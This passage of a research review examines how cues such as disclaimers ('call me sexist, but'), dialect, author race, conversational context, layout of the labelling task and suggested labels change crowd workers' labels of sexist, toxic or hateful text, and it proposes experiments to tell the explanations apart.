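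The judges also answered different questions. El-Alayli and colleagues asked about arrogance, the fault the speaker had named. None of the five product experiments cleanly tests whether a disclaimer changes how people judge the fault it names. "God bless it" and "don't get me wrong" name no fault. The Dutch phrase about being difficult does, but the researchers pooled it with "I still think it's great". The phrase about being mean appeared in the watch experiment, where participants rated the watch but not the reviewer. A reviewer who says "I don't want to be mean, but" may seem both more considerate and meaner than one who doesn't.

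A reader can brace for something unpleasant and still appreciate the warning. McGill, one of the three researchers, suggests something like this in an interview with Chicago Booth, the business school where she teaches. She says that such a phrase conveys "I am not a crank", but she also advises anyone who hears one to "dive under the desk". Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were quicker to recognise a remark as a threat to someone's public image when a softening phrase came before it.

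Labelling for sexism resembles the arrogance studies more than the product reviews, because workers judge the same fault that the phrase names and are already looking for it. In the television experiment, half the Mechanical Turk workers first read a prompt to consider whether the reviewer had an ulterior motive. For them, the phrase barely raised likeability (5.0 with it, 4.9 without), while the gain in credibility shrank only from 0.8 to 0.6 points. These figures are rough because each group had only about 17 people, and the credibility gain without the prompt was barely significant. (Hamilton and colleagues give its p-value as below 0.01, but their test statistic implies about 0.05.) Still, workers looking for sexism probably read more like those who saw the prompt, so a polite opening is unlikely to make them much more lenient towards a tweet.

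### Accepting a charge and denying it

Sociologists have studied disclaimers since *Disclaimers* (Hewitt and Stokes, 1975) distinguished several types. Speakers who say "I'm not sexist, but" try to deflect the charge of sexism by denying it. With "Call me sexist, but", the speaker accepts that others may make the charge and continues anyway. He doesn't quite confess to being sexist, but implies that he doesn't care what they say or that they would be wrong.

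The philosopher Jennifer Saul calls the denying kind of disclaimer a figleaf. In *Racist and sexist figleaves*, Saul explains that a figleaf blocks the conclusion that the speaker has broken a social norm, and gives "I have great respect for women, but" as an example. In *Racial Figleaves, the Shifting Boundaries of the Permissible* (2017), Saul thinks that a bare "I'm not a racist, but" usually fails. If only a racist would make the remark, listeners doubt the denial, and many know that racists often deny being racist.

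Figleaves can affect how people label texts as well as what they think of speakers. Saul argues that many people think of racism as a matter of individual beliefs and intentions, so once they decide that a speaker isn't racist, they conclude that the remark isn't racist either. A worker who thinks of sexism the same way could label a tweet based on what they infer about the speaker.

Saul also describes people, often older ones, who sincerely say "I'm not a racist, but" before any comment remotely related to black people. The phrase may make an outsider suspect racism in a comment that would have raised no suspicion on its own. This conflicts with El-Alayli and colleagues' finding that a disclaimer doesn't hurt a harmless remark. Both could be right if a remark about race leaves more room for suspicion than the harmless remarks in their studies, but nobody seems to have tested this.

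Some figleaves work better than Saul expects. According to the news site PsyPost, Thai and colleagues showed 85 white and 76 Asian Americans a fake Facebook profile of a white man who had made anti-Asian comments. Participants rated him less racist if he had opened with "some of my best friends are Asian, but" or a similar phrase than if he had not. If the phrase had only led readers to expect racism, they should have rated him more racist. It may have helped because a claim to have Asian friends, unlike a bare denial, looks like evidence.

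Denying prejudice can also reveal it. In the experiments reported in *Detecting Prejudice From Egalitarianism*, Black Americans read statements in which white Americans declared themselves unprejudiced, and accurately inferred the writers' underlying racial attitudes. The readers found the statements more offensive than the writers did. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Insisting You're Not Racist May Backfire*, the most telling sign was dehumanising or objectifying language, such as "I have a great relationship with the Blacks". Mentions of personal contact with Black people did not indicate the writers' attitudes. Much of the information available to readers therefore lay in the writers' own wording, and a stock phrase that thousands of people use offers fewer such clues.

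The evidence on phrases that accept a charge, such as "call me sexist, but", is less direct. Strauss (2004), in *Cultural Standing in Expression of Opinion*, argues that speakers should signal how controversial an opinion is, partly to show that they know what others think. If someone presents a commonplace as daring, listeners assume that the person is joking or doesn't understand the culture. Her example is a speaker who opens with "You may think this is crazy" and then recommends being kind to others. This fits the ironic use of "call me sexist, but" before a remark few people would object to. The phrase then marks the tweet as a joke, and readers who notice that should find it less sexist.

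*Knowing Thyself* (Wald, 2023) reports ten studies of boasting, in which openings such as "I'm not that smart, but" made speakers more believable and likeable if listeners already doubted their ability. The openings made these speakers seem self-aware and sincere. When listeners already found a speaker credible, the openings had no effect or backfired. Workers know nothing about who wrote a tweet, so these findings don't clearly predict how a disclaimer would affect their judgements.

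In other, more relevant experiments by Wald, people who showed they knew how others saw them were trusted more if they behaved well but less if they behaved badly, because the bad behaviour looked more deliberate. A man who says "call me sexist, but" can't claim he didn't realise how his remark would sound. If Wald's finding carries over, accepting the charge of sexism should make someone who posts a plainly sexist tweet look worse.

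No published experiment seems to compare phrases that accept a label with phrases that deny it before the same remark, so results for "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but" can't be assumed to hold for "call me sexist, but". Readers should expect a sexist remark whether the writer accepts or denies being sexist, since both warn of one, but they could draw quite different conclusions about the writer's intent.

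### How an experiment could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions for remarks that readers would find harmless, ambiguous or plainly sexist without the phrase.

| Explanation | Harmless remark | Ambiguous remark | Plainly sexist remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible concept | No change, because the concept doesn't fit | More "sexist" labels | No change, because almost everyone already says "sexist" |
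| Expectation | Little or no change | More "sexist" labels | Same labels, perhaps given faster |
| Inference about the speaker | No change if the phrase seems ironic, more "sexist" labels if it suggests a hidden slight | More "sexist" labels, unless the phrase seems ironic | Same labels, but a different opinion of the speaker |
| Guess about the task | More "sexist" labels | More "sexist" labels | No change |

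The phrase damages a dataset most when the remark after it is ambiguous, but ambiguous remarks are the least useful for working out why, because every explanation predicts roughly the same rise in sexist labels. Harmless remarks are more informative. If the phrase made workers label "Call me sexist, but I had soup for lunch" as sexist, the most likely reasons would be that they were guessing what the requester wanted or not reading to the end.

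Moving the phrase after the remark would help to isolate the role of expectation. In "I would never let my wife carry the luggage. Call me sexist", the worker reads the remark before any warning, but the word "sexist" can still bring the concept to mind, and the speaker still shows that he knows how he sounds. If the phrase's effect disappeared, expectation would be the best explanation, whereas an unchanged effect could probably be explained without it.

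Researchers could isolate accessibility by putting the word "sexist" in an unrelated tweet by someone else, just before the tweet to be labelled. This is close to what Higgins and colleagues did. The first tweet would give no information about the person who wrote the second, so a rise in "sexist" labels could not come from an inference about that person. A rise would be surprising, given the replication record and the fact that the labelling page already contains the word.

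Changing the instructions could test whether experimenter demand contributes to the disclaimer's effect. Some workers would be told that the requester has no preferred answer and will pay for every completed task. If the disclaimer affected them less than it affected workers under the usual terms, at least part of its effect would come from a wish to please the requester. The test would only work if workers believed this assurance, and those who have lost pay over rejected tasks may not.

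Comparing "call me sexist, but" with "I'm not sexist, but" would test whether workers' inferences about the speaker affect their labels. Both phrases contain the word "sexist" and both give a warning, so accessibility and demand predict about the same effect for each. Expectation does too, if the phrases predict sexist remarks equally well. Researchers could check this by searching for tweets with each phrase, removing the phrase, and having workers label the remaining text. If the effects still differed, that would suggest that workers respond to what the speaker admits or denies. It would help to have workers rate separately how sexist the remark is and how sexist its author seems, both on seven-point scales, because a yes-or-no label wouldn't show that the phrase made a plainly sexist tweet seem slightly worse.

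Such comparisons need more data than the basic test. If one phrase raised the share of "sexist" labels for ambiguous remarks from 60% to 70% and the other raised it only to 65%, researchers would need about 4,000 judgements for each phrase to detect the five-point gap, with the same assumptions as before (20 labels per worker, a correlation of 0.1 and an 80% chance of detection). At six cents a judgement, that would cost roughly $240 per phrase.

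## Swear words, dialect, author race and preceding comments as cues

No one seems to have run these comparisons with disclaimers, but researchers have run similar ones with other cues. They have told workers the likely race of a tweet's author, shown or hidden the comment that a post answers, and compared how different people react to swearing and dialect. Their papers include the numbers missing from the disclaimer pilot, and they show that a cue can make a text look either less or more harmful.

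*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) takes two sentences from a public test suite: "That's a great fucking idea" and "What is it with you fucking women?" Both contain the same swear word, but only the second attacks anyone. They are easy to judge because the rest of each sentence makes its meaning clear. When it doesn't, a worker has to rely on the swear word or on information from outside the text, such as who wrote it and what came before.

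### Telling workers who wrote a tweet

African American English is a group of dialects that many Black Americans use, and some of its everyday words look like insults to outsiders. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it "offensive" in one set (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.36). Workers may have misread the dialect, but the first set was collected by searching for terms on a hate speech list, which may also have picked out the harsher tweets in that dialect.

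To see how much depended on the workers, the team had three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets drawn from the two sets. Each tweet received five ratings in each group. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw a computer program's estimate of its dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with its author's likely race. All the workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The team scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0.

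| Ratings of tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone, mean score | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone, share answering "yes" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you, mean score | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Offensive to you, share answering "yes" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information lowered the "offensive to anyone" score, but only race had a statistically significant effect on what workers found offensive themselves. The team's t-test treated all the ratings as independent, but the main result would survive a correction for this. If half the tweets were in African American English, and two answers by the same worker had a correlation of 0.1, the drop from 0.55 to 0.44 would still be about five times its standard error.

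Majority labels would have shifted more than individual answers did. A tweet that got "yes" answers at its group's average rate would have had a 36% chance of at least three "yes" answers out of five in the control group, and a 16% chance when workers saw the author's race.

The reason the ratings fell is less clear, because the workers saw more than a dialect or race label. They also read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, and that the suffix "-ass" is harmless in African American English. The race version included worked examples, among them two tweets by Black authors that were both marked as not toxic. It also included a warning that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks in future. Workers could have learned something true about the dialect from these instructions, or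 they could have worked out which answer the requester wanted.

Sap and colleagues also suggest that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may adjust their answers. Three quarters of the workers were white. This motive should be strongest when workers are told that the author is probably Black, and that was the only condition in which their own reactions clearly softened. But the same pattern would appear if race were easier to understand than the name of a dialect. Another group that saw the author's race without the advice about words would have helped to separate these explanations.

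Whether workers should use such information depends on what the labels are for. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind had people rate text written by language models, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues left out the notes about race and dialect. They reasoned that members of a group can reclaim a slur, but a language model has no identity and so can't use a reclaimed term safely. They accept that this approach would be wrong for some applications. The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) judged recordings of human speakers, but were told not to draw conclusions about who was speaking. In one recording, the right label depended on whether the speaker meant a racial slur as an insult or as a reclaimed word.

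A worker might take the disclaimer "call me sexist, but" as evidence of what the writer knew and intended, but would have no reason to do so if a machine wrote the sentence. The phrase would still lead the worker to expect something sexist, and it would still contain the word "sexist".

### Showing workers the conversation

Annotators usually see a post on its own, but *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a survey in which more than half of the Mechanical Turk workers wanted more context for confusing tasks.

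In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) measured how context affects labels. From a set of about 100,000 tweets, they kept the 8,018 that were still online and had at least one earlier tweet in the same thread. Mechanical Turk workers first labelled these as abusive or not after reading the earlier tweets. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same 8,018 tweets without seeing the earlier ones. Each tweet got three labels per round, and the majority label was used.

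Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them without the conversation, and 800 (10%) when they saw them with it. One of the tweets whose label changed reads "I'm fucking hanging up now", followed by a click. It looks like the end of an angry phone call when read alone, but in the thread it is a joke, because the other person has just described planning a furious call about an unanswered email.

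Both rounds used the same pool of workers and the same guidelines, so the comparison is fair, though not perfect. The team didn't randomise the order of the rounds, so a change in the pool's standards over three months could explain some of the difference. The tweets may also have been unusually mild, and context can excuse a mild tweet more easily than a vicious one. The team could retrieve only 38% of the original abusive tweets, against 55% of the others, and the worst ones were probably the most likely to be missing.

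Menini and colleagues add that workers considered fewer tweets abusive as conversations got longer. But in their own counts, tweets from long threads got fewer abusive labels even when workers saw them alone, which weakens this claim.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive, tweet shown alone | Abusive, conversation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18% | 10% |
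| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14% | 6% |

The drop was about eight percentage points in every row, but the relative drop was larger for the longest threads (56%) than for the shortest (42%), so length may matter somewhat.

The team checked each tweet against a list of profanities and calculated the correlation between containing a profanity and being labelled abusive. It was 0.77 when workers saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. Part of this drop is arithmetic. If 18% of the tweets contained a swear word and workers called only 10% abusive, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.71 even if every abusive tweet contained one. But 0.39 is far below that limit. Workers seem to have treated swearing as a sign of abuse when they had only the tweet, and relied on it much less when they could see the conversation.

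Better information doesn't always produce better labels, however. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, went through the 1,070 tweets whose majority label differed between the two rounds. In 81% of them the label had gone from abusive to not abusive with context. One of the three researchers then judged why each label had changed:

| Reason for the change | Share of changed labels |
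|---|---|
| The conversation was needed to judge the tweet | 55% |
| Workers were wrong without the conversation, but the tweet alone should have been enough | 21% |
| Workers were wrong with the conversation, which may have misled them | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way | 14% |

An example of the third kind is a tweet that calls a president "a disgusting excuse for a human". Workers labelled it abusive when they saw it alone but not when they saw it among other tweets criticising him for sexual assault. The researcher thought the first label was right. These percentages rest on the opinion of one person, who knew which label came from which round. Still, they roughly estimate how often labels changed because workers understood the text better and how often because workers were misled, a distinction that matters for any cue.

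### When context makes comments look worse

*Toxicity Detection*, the earlier experiment that used separate groups of workers, seemed to find the opposite. Its 250 comments came from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Workers who saw the discussion title and the preceding comment labelled 16 comments toxic (6.4%), while those who saw neither labelled 11 toxic (4.4%). Nine comments were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

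With so few changes, the direction of the effect is uncertain. If context were equally likely to change a label either way, a split at least as lopsided as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. The researchers report a significant increase, but their test treats the two sets of labels as unrelated samples instead of comparing each comment's two labels. They also asked the workers who saw context whether the preceding comment was more or less toxic, because workers in preliminary trials had tended to ignore long contexts. This extra question might have made those workers more alert to toxicity.

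The same team's larger experiment gives firmer support for an increase. Workers labelled 20,000 random talk-page comments, half with context and half without. The toxic share was 1.5% with context and 0.6% without. The two halves contained different comments, but with 10,000 in each, chance differences between the comments can't explain the gap. Differences between the two groups of workers still could, since a few strict workers can have a large effect on such a rare label.

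In a follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a large public collection of online comments. About ten annotators had already labelled each post without context. The team hired five new annotators per post, showed them the preceding comment as well, and compared the share of each group that called the post toxic. This share was lower with context for 24.3% of posts, higher for 9.6%, and the same for the rest.

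Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with the 2020 study, but they misreport that study's result. They write that annotators who saw the preceding post perceived fewer posts as toxic, when toxic labels actually became more common with context in both of the 2020 experiments. Menini and colleagues correctly describe the 2020 result as the opposite of their own, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse, also says that most of the changes were towards "toxic". Four of the six researchers behind the follow-up had worked on the 2020 study, so the error was probably a slip in the writing.

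The follow-up's result is also weaker than it looks, because ten annotators rated each post without context and only five rated it with context. Suppose each annotator has a 5% chance of calling a post toxic, with or without context. At least one of ten annotators will do so 40% of the time, but at least one of five only 23% of the time. The toxic share would then appear to fall with context in 31% of cases and rise in 21%, even though context made no difference. As the chance of a toxic vote gets smaller, the ratio of falls to rises approaches two to one. The observed ratio was about two and a half to one, so much of the imbalance could come from the difference in group size. The team also found fewer posts with a toxic share above 0.2 when annotators had context, which group size explains less easily. Context probably did lower the toxicity ratings of these posts, but it is unclear by how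 much.

The Wikipedia and Twitter results are easier to reconcile when we consider how many comments were initially labelled toxic, since only those can lose the label.

| Study | Toxic or abusive without context | Lost the label with context | Harmless without context | Gained the label with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity Detection* (Wikipedia) | 11 | 4 (36%) | 239 | 9 (4%) |
| Menini and colleagues (Twitter) | 1,472 | about 867 (59%) | 6,546 | about 203 (3%) |

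In both studies, context removed the label from a large part of the harmful comments and added it to a small part of the harmless ones. The Wikipedia set contained so few toxic comments that the 4% of non-toxic comments that gained the label outnumbered the toxic ones that lost it. If labels changed at the rates in the Twitter study, context would lower the harmful share of a dataset if more than about 5% of its comments started out harmful, and raise it otherwise. This threshold is rough, because some labels would change in any second round of labelling and a rate based on 11 comments is very imprecise. Even so, the same cue can raise the harmful share of one dataset and lower that of another when people read it the same way in both.

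For *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) collected 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. One group of Mechanical Turk workers saw only the comment, and another also saw the title and image of the post it answered. Workers chose "toxic" 33.5% of the time without this context and 37.9% with it.

The workers with context had to judge the sample as a whole, though, and the title or image could be offensive too. When they labelled a sample toxic, they also identified which part made it toxic, and they chose the comment in 81.2% of cases. If that share applies to the individual labels, workers with context found the comment itself toxic about 31% of the time, slightly less often than workers who saw it alone. The increase may therefore come from counting toxic titles and images, not from workers judging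 the comments more harshly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which uses language models as annotators, avoids this ambiguity by prompting the model to rate "the toxicity of the reply only".

### Who reacts to which cue

Different people can also react to context in opposite ways, which an average can hide. Madhyastha and colleagues recruited separate groups of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning workers for 500 of their comments. Three workers from each group judged each comment in each condition. The title and image raised the share of samples that a majority called toxic from 27% to 35% among left-leaning workers and from 23% to 31% among centrists, but lowered it from 10% to 5% among right-leaning workers.

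Different people worked with and without context, so part of the fall may reflect which right-leaning workers happened to take which task. No one could label more than 50 samples, so each group had at least 30 members, but that is not many given how much individuals differ. The share of samples that at least one of the three right-leaning workers called toxic also fell, from 46% to 33%, while it rose in the other two groups.

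To explain such differences, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked annotators about their beliefs as well as their backgrounds. In the first of two studies, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 15 posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people, with no overlap. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators.

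In the first study, the more workers valued tradition, the more offensive they rated the posts with swearing (a correlation of 0.25). Conservatives (0.17) and people who believe in one correct way to use English (0.11) also rated these posts as more offensive. For the posts in African American English, no attitude correlated significantly with offensiveness ratings, and Black and white workers gave similar ratings. But in the second study, where the posts could also contain swearing, conservatives and traditionalists rated posts in this dialect as more offensive.

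These relationships are modest, since a correlation of 0.25 means that differences in traditionalism account for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Attitudes correlated much more strongly with ratings of what a post said. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. If sexism works the same way, a worker's views about women should affect their labels more than their reaction to an opening phrase does, and a study of disclaimers would need to measure both.

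Sap and colleagues didn't compare the posts with otherwise identical versions that lacked the swearing or dialect, so their study shows who objects to such posts but not how much a swear word changes a person's rating. A traditionalist might dislike the posts for some other reason. The first study also had only five posts of each kind, so one unusual post could have a large influence on the results.

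Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked at many more cues at once. They reanalysed four English datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful posts that included individual ratings and details about the annotators. They used software to extract more than 300 features of each text, such as the number of slurs or long words, and discarded those that largely duplicated others. Their statistical model then estimated how ratings depended on the remaining features, the annotators' traits, and combinations of the two. The model pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, so those that remain are fairly clear.

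In a set of 1,500 Reddit comments, hateful words were associated with higher ratings of offensiveness, mostly among older annotators, and made little difference to the youngest annotators' ratings. Words for moral failings were associated with lower ratings. The researchers read the comments containing them and found that many were ironic or criticised someone's position on moral grounds. Anyone judging these comments by counting harsh words would therefore misjudge them, as they would misjudge the joke about the phone call by counting swear words.

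In another dataset, on toxicity, none of the text features had a clear effect alone, but several did in combination with annotators' traits. For example, women seemed to react more strongly than others to slurs about prostitution. *ModelCitizens* (2025), however, reports that annotators who weren't women gave higher toxicity ratings than women did to content aimed at women. Both findings can be true, because a dataset of content about women includes much besides slurs, and women may find some of it harmless while others think they ought to object to it.

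Such patterns are not very stable, even among similar annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of the toxicity dataset into two halves with similar backgrounds. Both halves had rated the same posts under the same instructions, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. The four datasets also had few effects in common. A priming effect measured in one group of workers may therefore differ noticeably in the next, so a careful study would repeat the measurement with new workers before relying on the size of the effect.

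They also found that, in a dataset of hate speech ratings, the effect of hedges, words that show a speaker's uncertainty, depended on the annotator's level of education. The disclaimer "Call me sexist, but" isn't a hedge, because the speaker doesn't doubt the remark. But both show how the speaker regards the claim, and some people may well pay more attention to that than others.

### How far the comparison with disclaimers goes

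The experiment on dialect and race makes it plausible that a few words beside a tweet can change the answers of one worker in ten. It doesn't show that a disclaimer such as "call me sexist, but" has this effect, because the experiment told workers how to interpret the added words, and workers get no such instructions for a disclaimer.

Workers relied heavily on swear words when they saw a tweet alone and much less when they saw the conversation, which suggests that a disclaimer would also matter most when workers see a tweet alone. The Cologne team's workers saw single tweets, so a disclaimer would have been one of their few clues to what the speaker meant if the team had left it in. A moderator who reads the whole thread might pay it less attention. Researchers could test this by showing some workers the earlier tweets and checking whether the disclaimer then affects their labels less.

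Swearing is also a poor model for a disclaimer because many people consider it part of toxicity. A worker who labels a tweet toxic because it contains swearing may be following Jigsaw's definition correctly. "Call me sexist, but" isn't rude, and it contains the name of the label. An author's race or an earlier comment can change how a worker understands a tweet, but neither states one of the answers the worker can choose.

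Conversations also differ from tweet to tweet, so they push some labels up and others down. Because the disclaimer is the same every time, it should mostly push labels towards "sexist", apart from ironic uses. This makes its average effect easier to measure than that of context.

The disclaimer pilot doesn't settle whether that effect is an error, but the work on conversations suggests a way to investigate. Anuchitanukul and colleagues read the tweets whose labels had changed and sorted them by whether the context had helped or misled. Researchers could do the same for tweets that workers label differently with and without "call me sexist, but", preferably with several judges who don't know which version each label came from.

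## Cues that come from the annotation task

Even if researchers delete "call me sexist, but" from a tweet and hide its author and the surrounding conversation, workers still get cues from the annotation task. The instructions, the examples, the order of the questions, the tweets they have just judged, and any suggested label can each change how they label the same text.

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a questionnaire can change the answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, discuss how such findings could improve training data. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, note that such effects are stronger for opinions than for facts, and whether a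 tweet is sexist is partly a matter of opinion.

### Which question comes first

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, had workers decide whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some workers chose on a single screen, and others answered two questions in turn. Kern and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, give the results:

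| Version | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Workers labelled 7.3 percentage points more tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came before the offensive language question than when it came after. Order may not fully explain the difference. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides on what appears to be the same experiment, shows that whether workers saw the second question depended on their first answer. Those who started with hate speech saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no", while those who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes".

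A worker in a hurry could therefore skip a question by answering "yes" to hate speech in one version or "no" to offensive language in the other, and both shortcuts would widen the gap. This explanation fits the figures, as about 18% of tweets got neither label when hate speech came first and about 27% when it came second. (The 33.8% in the table must exclude hateful tweets, because workers could call a tweet hateful only after calling it offensive.) Tweets that lost the hate speech label mostly ended up with no label instead of the offensive language label.

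### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut by asking both questions regardless of the first answer. They randomly assigned 917 American workers to five layouts and collected three judgements on each of 3,000 tweets in every layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both options on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
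| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

With two screens per tweet, changing the order of the questions moved the hate speech share by only 1.4 points. This supports the idea that shortcuts caused much of the earlier gap, although the two experiments also used different samples of tweets. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant (t = 5.93). But with about 9,000 judgements per layout, a simple test gives a t of only about 2, and accounting for each worker giving up to 50 judgements would normally lower it. Comparing labels for the same tweets could raise it, but the difference may still be partly due to chance.

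The layout as a whole mattered more, since the hate speech share ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts. Workers used both labels least when both options were on one screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or thought harder about the difference between the two categories. Kern and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they regret not testing the options in reverse order. Samory and colleagues also put two lists on one page, but their workers had to choose from both, so they couldn't skip one in the same way.

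The tutorial may have added to the differences. It defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements of hate speech, but included an example of a tweet that was both. A worker who remembered the definition would tick one box for a hateful tweet, and a worker who remembered the example might tick two.

To see whether the layout affected classifiers, the team trained separate models on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, and averaged the results of ten training runs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a label and its accuracy on tweets without it. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models trained on the one-screen labels did worst on offensive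 language.

These differences are small, and they don't show which layout is best, because the test labels came from the same five layouts and there was no independent correct answer. Models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts. If each layout had led workers to apply a different idea of hate speech, testing on labels from the same layout should have helped. The layouts may instead have changed how readily or carefully workers applied the same idea.

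The scores also depended on which test labels the team used. If a researcher removes a cue phrase and redesigns the labelling page at the same time, they can't tell which change caused a difference in a classifier's accuracy.

### Earlier tweets as a standard of comparison

Workers also judge a tweet against the ones they have just read. In the slides by Eckman and colleagues, workers called moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. If five workers labelled a tweet with these chances, the majority would call it hate speech 52% of the time after milder tweets and 20% of the time after more hateful ones.

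This is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect. All 1,007 workers seem to have labelled the same 20 tweets, so only a few tweets can have been in the middle group. The team calls the results preliminary and reports "some evidence" of order effects.

Workers who read several hateful tweets seem to have raised their standard for what counts as hateful. Accessibility predicts the opposite, because reading those tweets should bring hate speech to mind and make the label seem to fit the next ambiguous tweet. A set of tweets collected by searching for "call me sexist, but" contains many sexist tweets, so a borderline tweet may look milder there than it would among ordinary tweets. This effect would partly offset any push towards "sexist" from the phrase itself, and it would remain after researchers deleted the phrase.

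Later tweets may also get less attention. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, workers who went through all their tweets twice gave fewer "yes" answers to whichever question came second. The share labelled offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower on the second pass, and the share labelled hate speech was 1.7 points lower. The researchers suspect boredom or fatigue but did not test for either. By the second pass, workers had also answered a different question about the same tweets, which could have changed how they read them.

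Showing each worker the tweets in a different random order prevents the same tweet from always following a harsh one. It doesn't remove the effect of the overall mix, because everyone still sees mostly sexist tweets if they make up most of the dataset. Researchers could reduce that effect by adding ordinary tweets, but they would pay for labels they don't need.

### Training annotators without biasing them

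Researchers sometimes influence annotators deliberately. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues told annotators to follow detailed guidelines strictly rather than their own idea of hate speech. Each annotator first practised on 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets. In the main task, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, mostly because so few tweets in a random sample are hateful. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) gave annotators feedback after a first stage so that they could adjust their criteria before the main task.

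A change in labels is better judged by whether an annotator could defend the new label by pointing to what influenced it. An annotator could point to a codebook that counts flattering stereotypes as sexist, whether or not one likes the codebook, but not to having just read ten worse tweets. The change alone doesn't show bias, since training is supposed to change labels. The researcher's intent doesn't rule bias out either, since a requester could intend to get biased labels.

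A codebook can also settle whether "call me sexist, but" is a good reason for a label by stating whether workers should judge only the remark that follows the phrase or everything the speaker wrote. If it doesn't, workers will decide for themselves, probably not all in the same way.

Even when the definition is sound, workers may learn to look for the word "sexist" if the sexist examples contain it, as one did in the codebook of Samory and colleagues. The tutorial by Kern and colleagues includes an example that teaches workers to consider a tweet's meaning even when it contains a cue. It shows a tweet that uses the team name "Redskins" while calling for a boycott of it, and explains that the tweet isn't hate speech because the writer is making an anti-racist statement. Researchers could put similar examples in the qualification test to check whether workers have learned to do this.

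In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) changed the questions they asked annotators. Annotators had to identify hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy. In an early pilot with one broad question, they barely agreed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). The team then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were "yes". In the next pilot, agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

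The two figures come from different measures, and the team didn't randomly assign annotators to the two versions. The second pilot also followed a qualification test, which only six of eight annotators passed. Removing annotators whose answers differ from the expected ones can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. A specialist who hadn't seen the annotators' labels did agree with the majority on 88.3% of 120 comments. But the specialist answered the same two questions, so this check can't show whether they were the right questions.

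### Suggested labels from a language model

Projects increasingly have a language model label the texts first and ask people to check its answers. Like the phrase "call me sexist, but", the model's answer can name one of the possible labels before the worker has decided. It may influence the worker more than the phrase does, because it appears to come from the requester rather than the writer of the text.

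Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of such suggestions. The task wasn't about toxicity. Crowd workers read 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus". Five people judged each excerpt in each of four conditions:

- no suggestions
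- a line of "suggested tags" below the excerpt, which GPT-4 had produced
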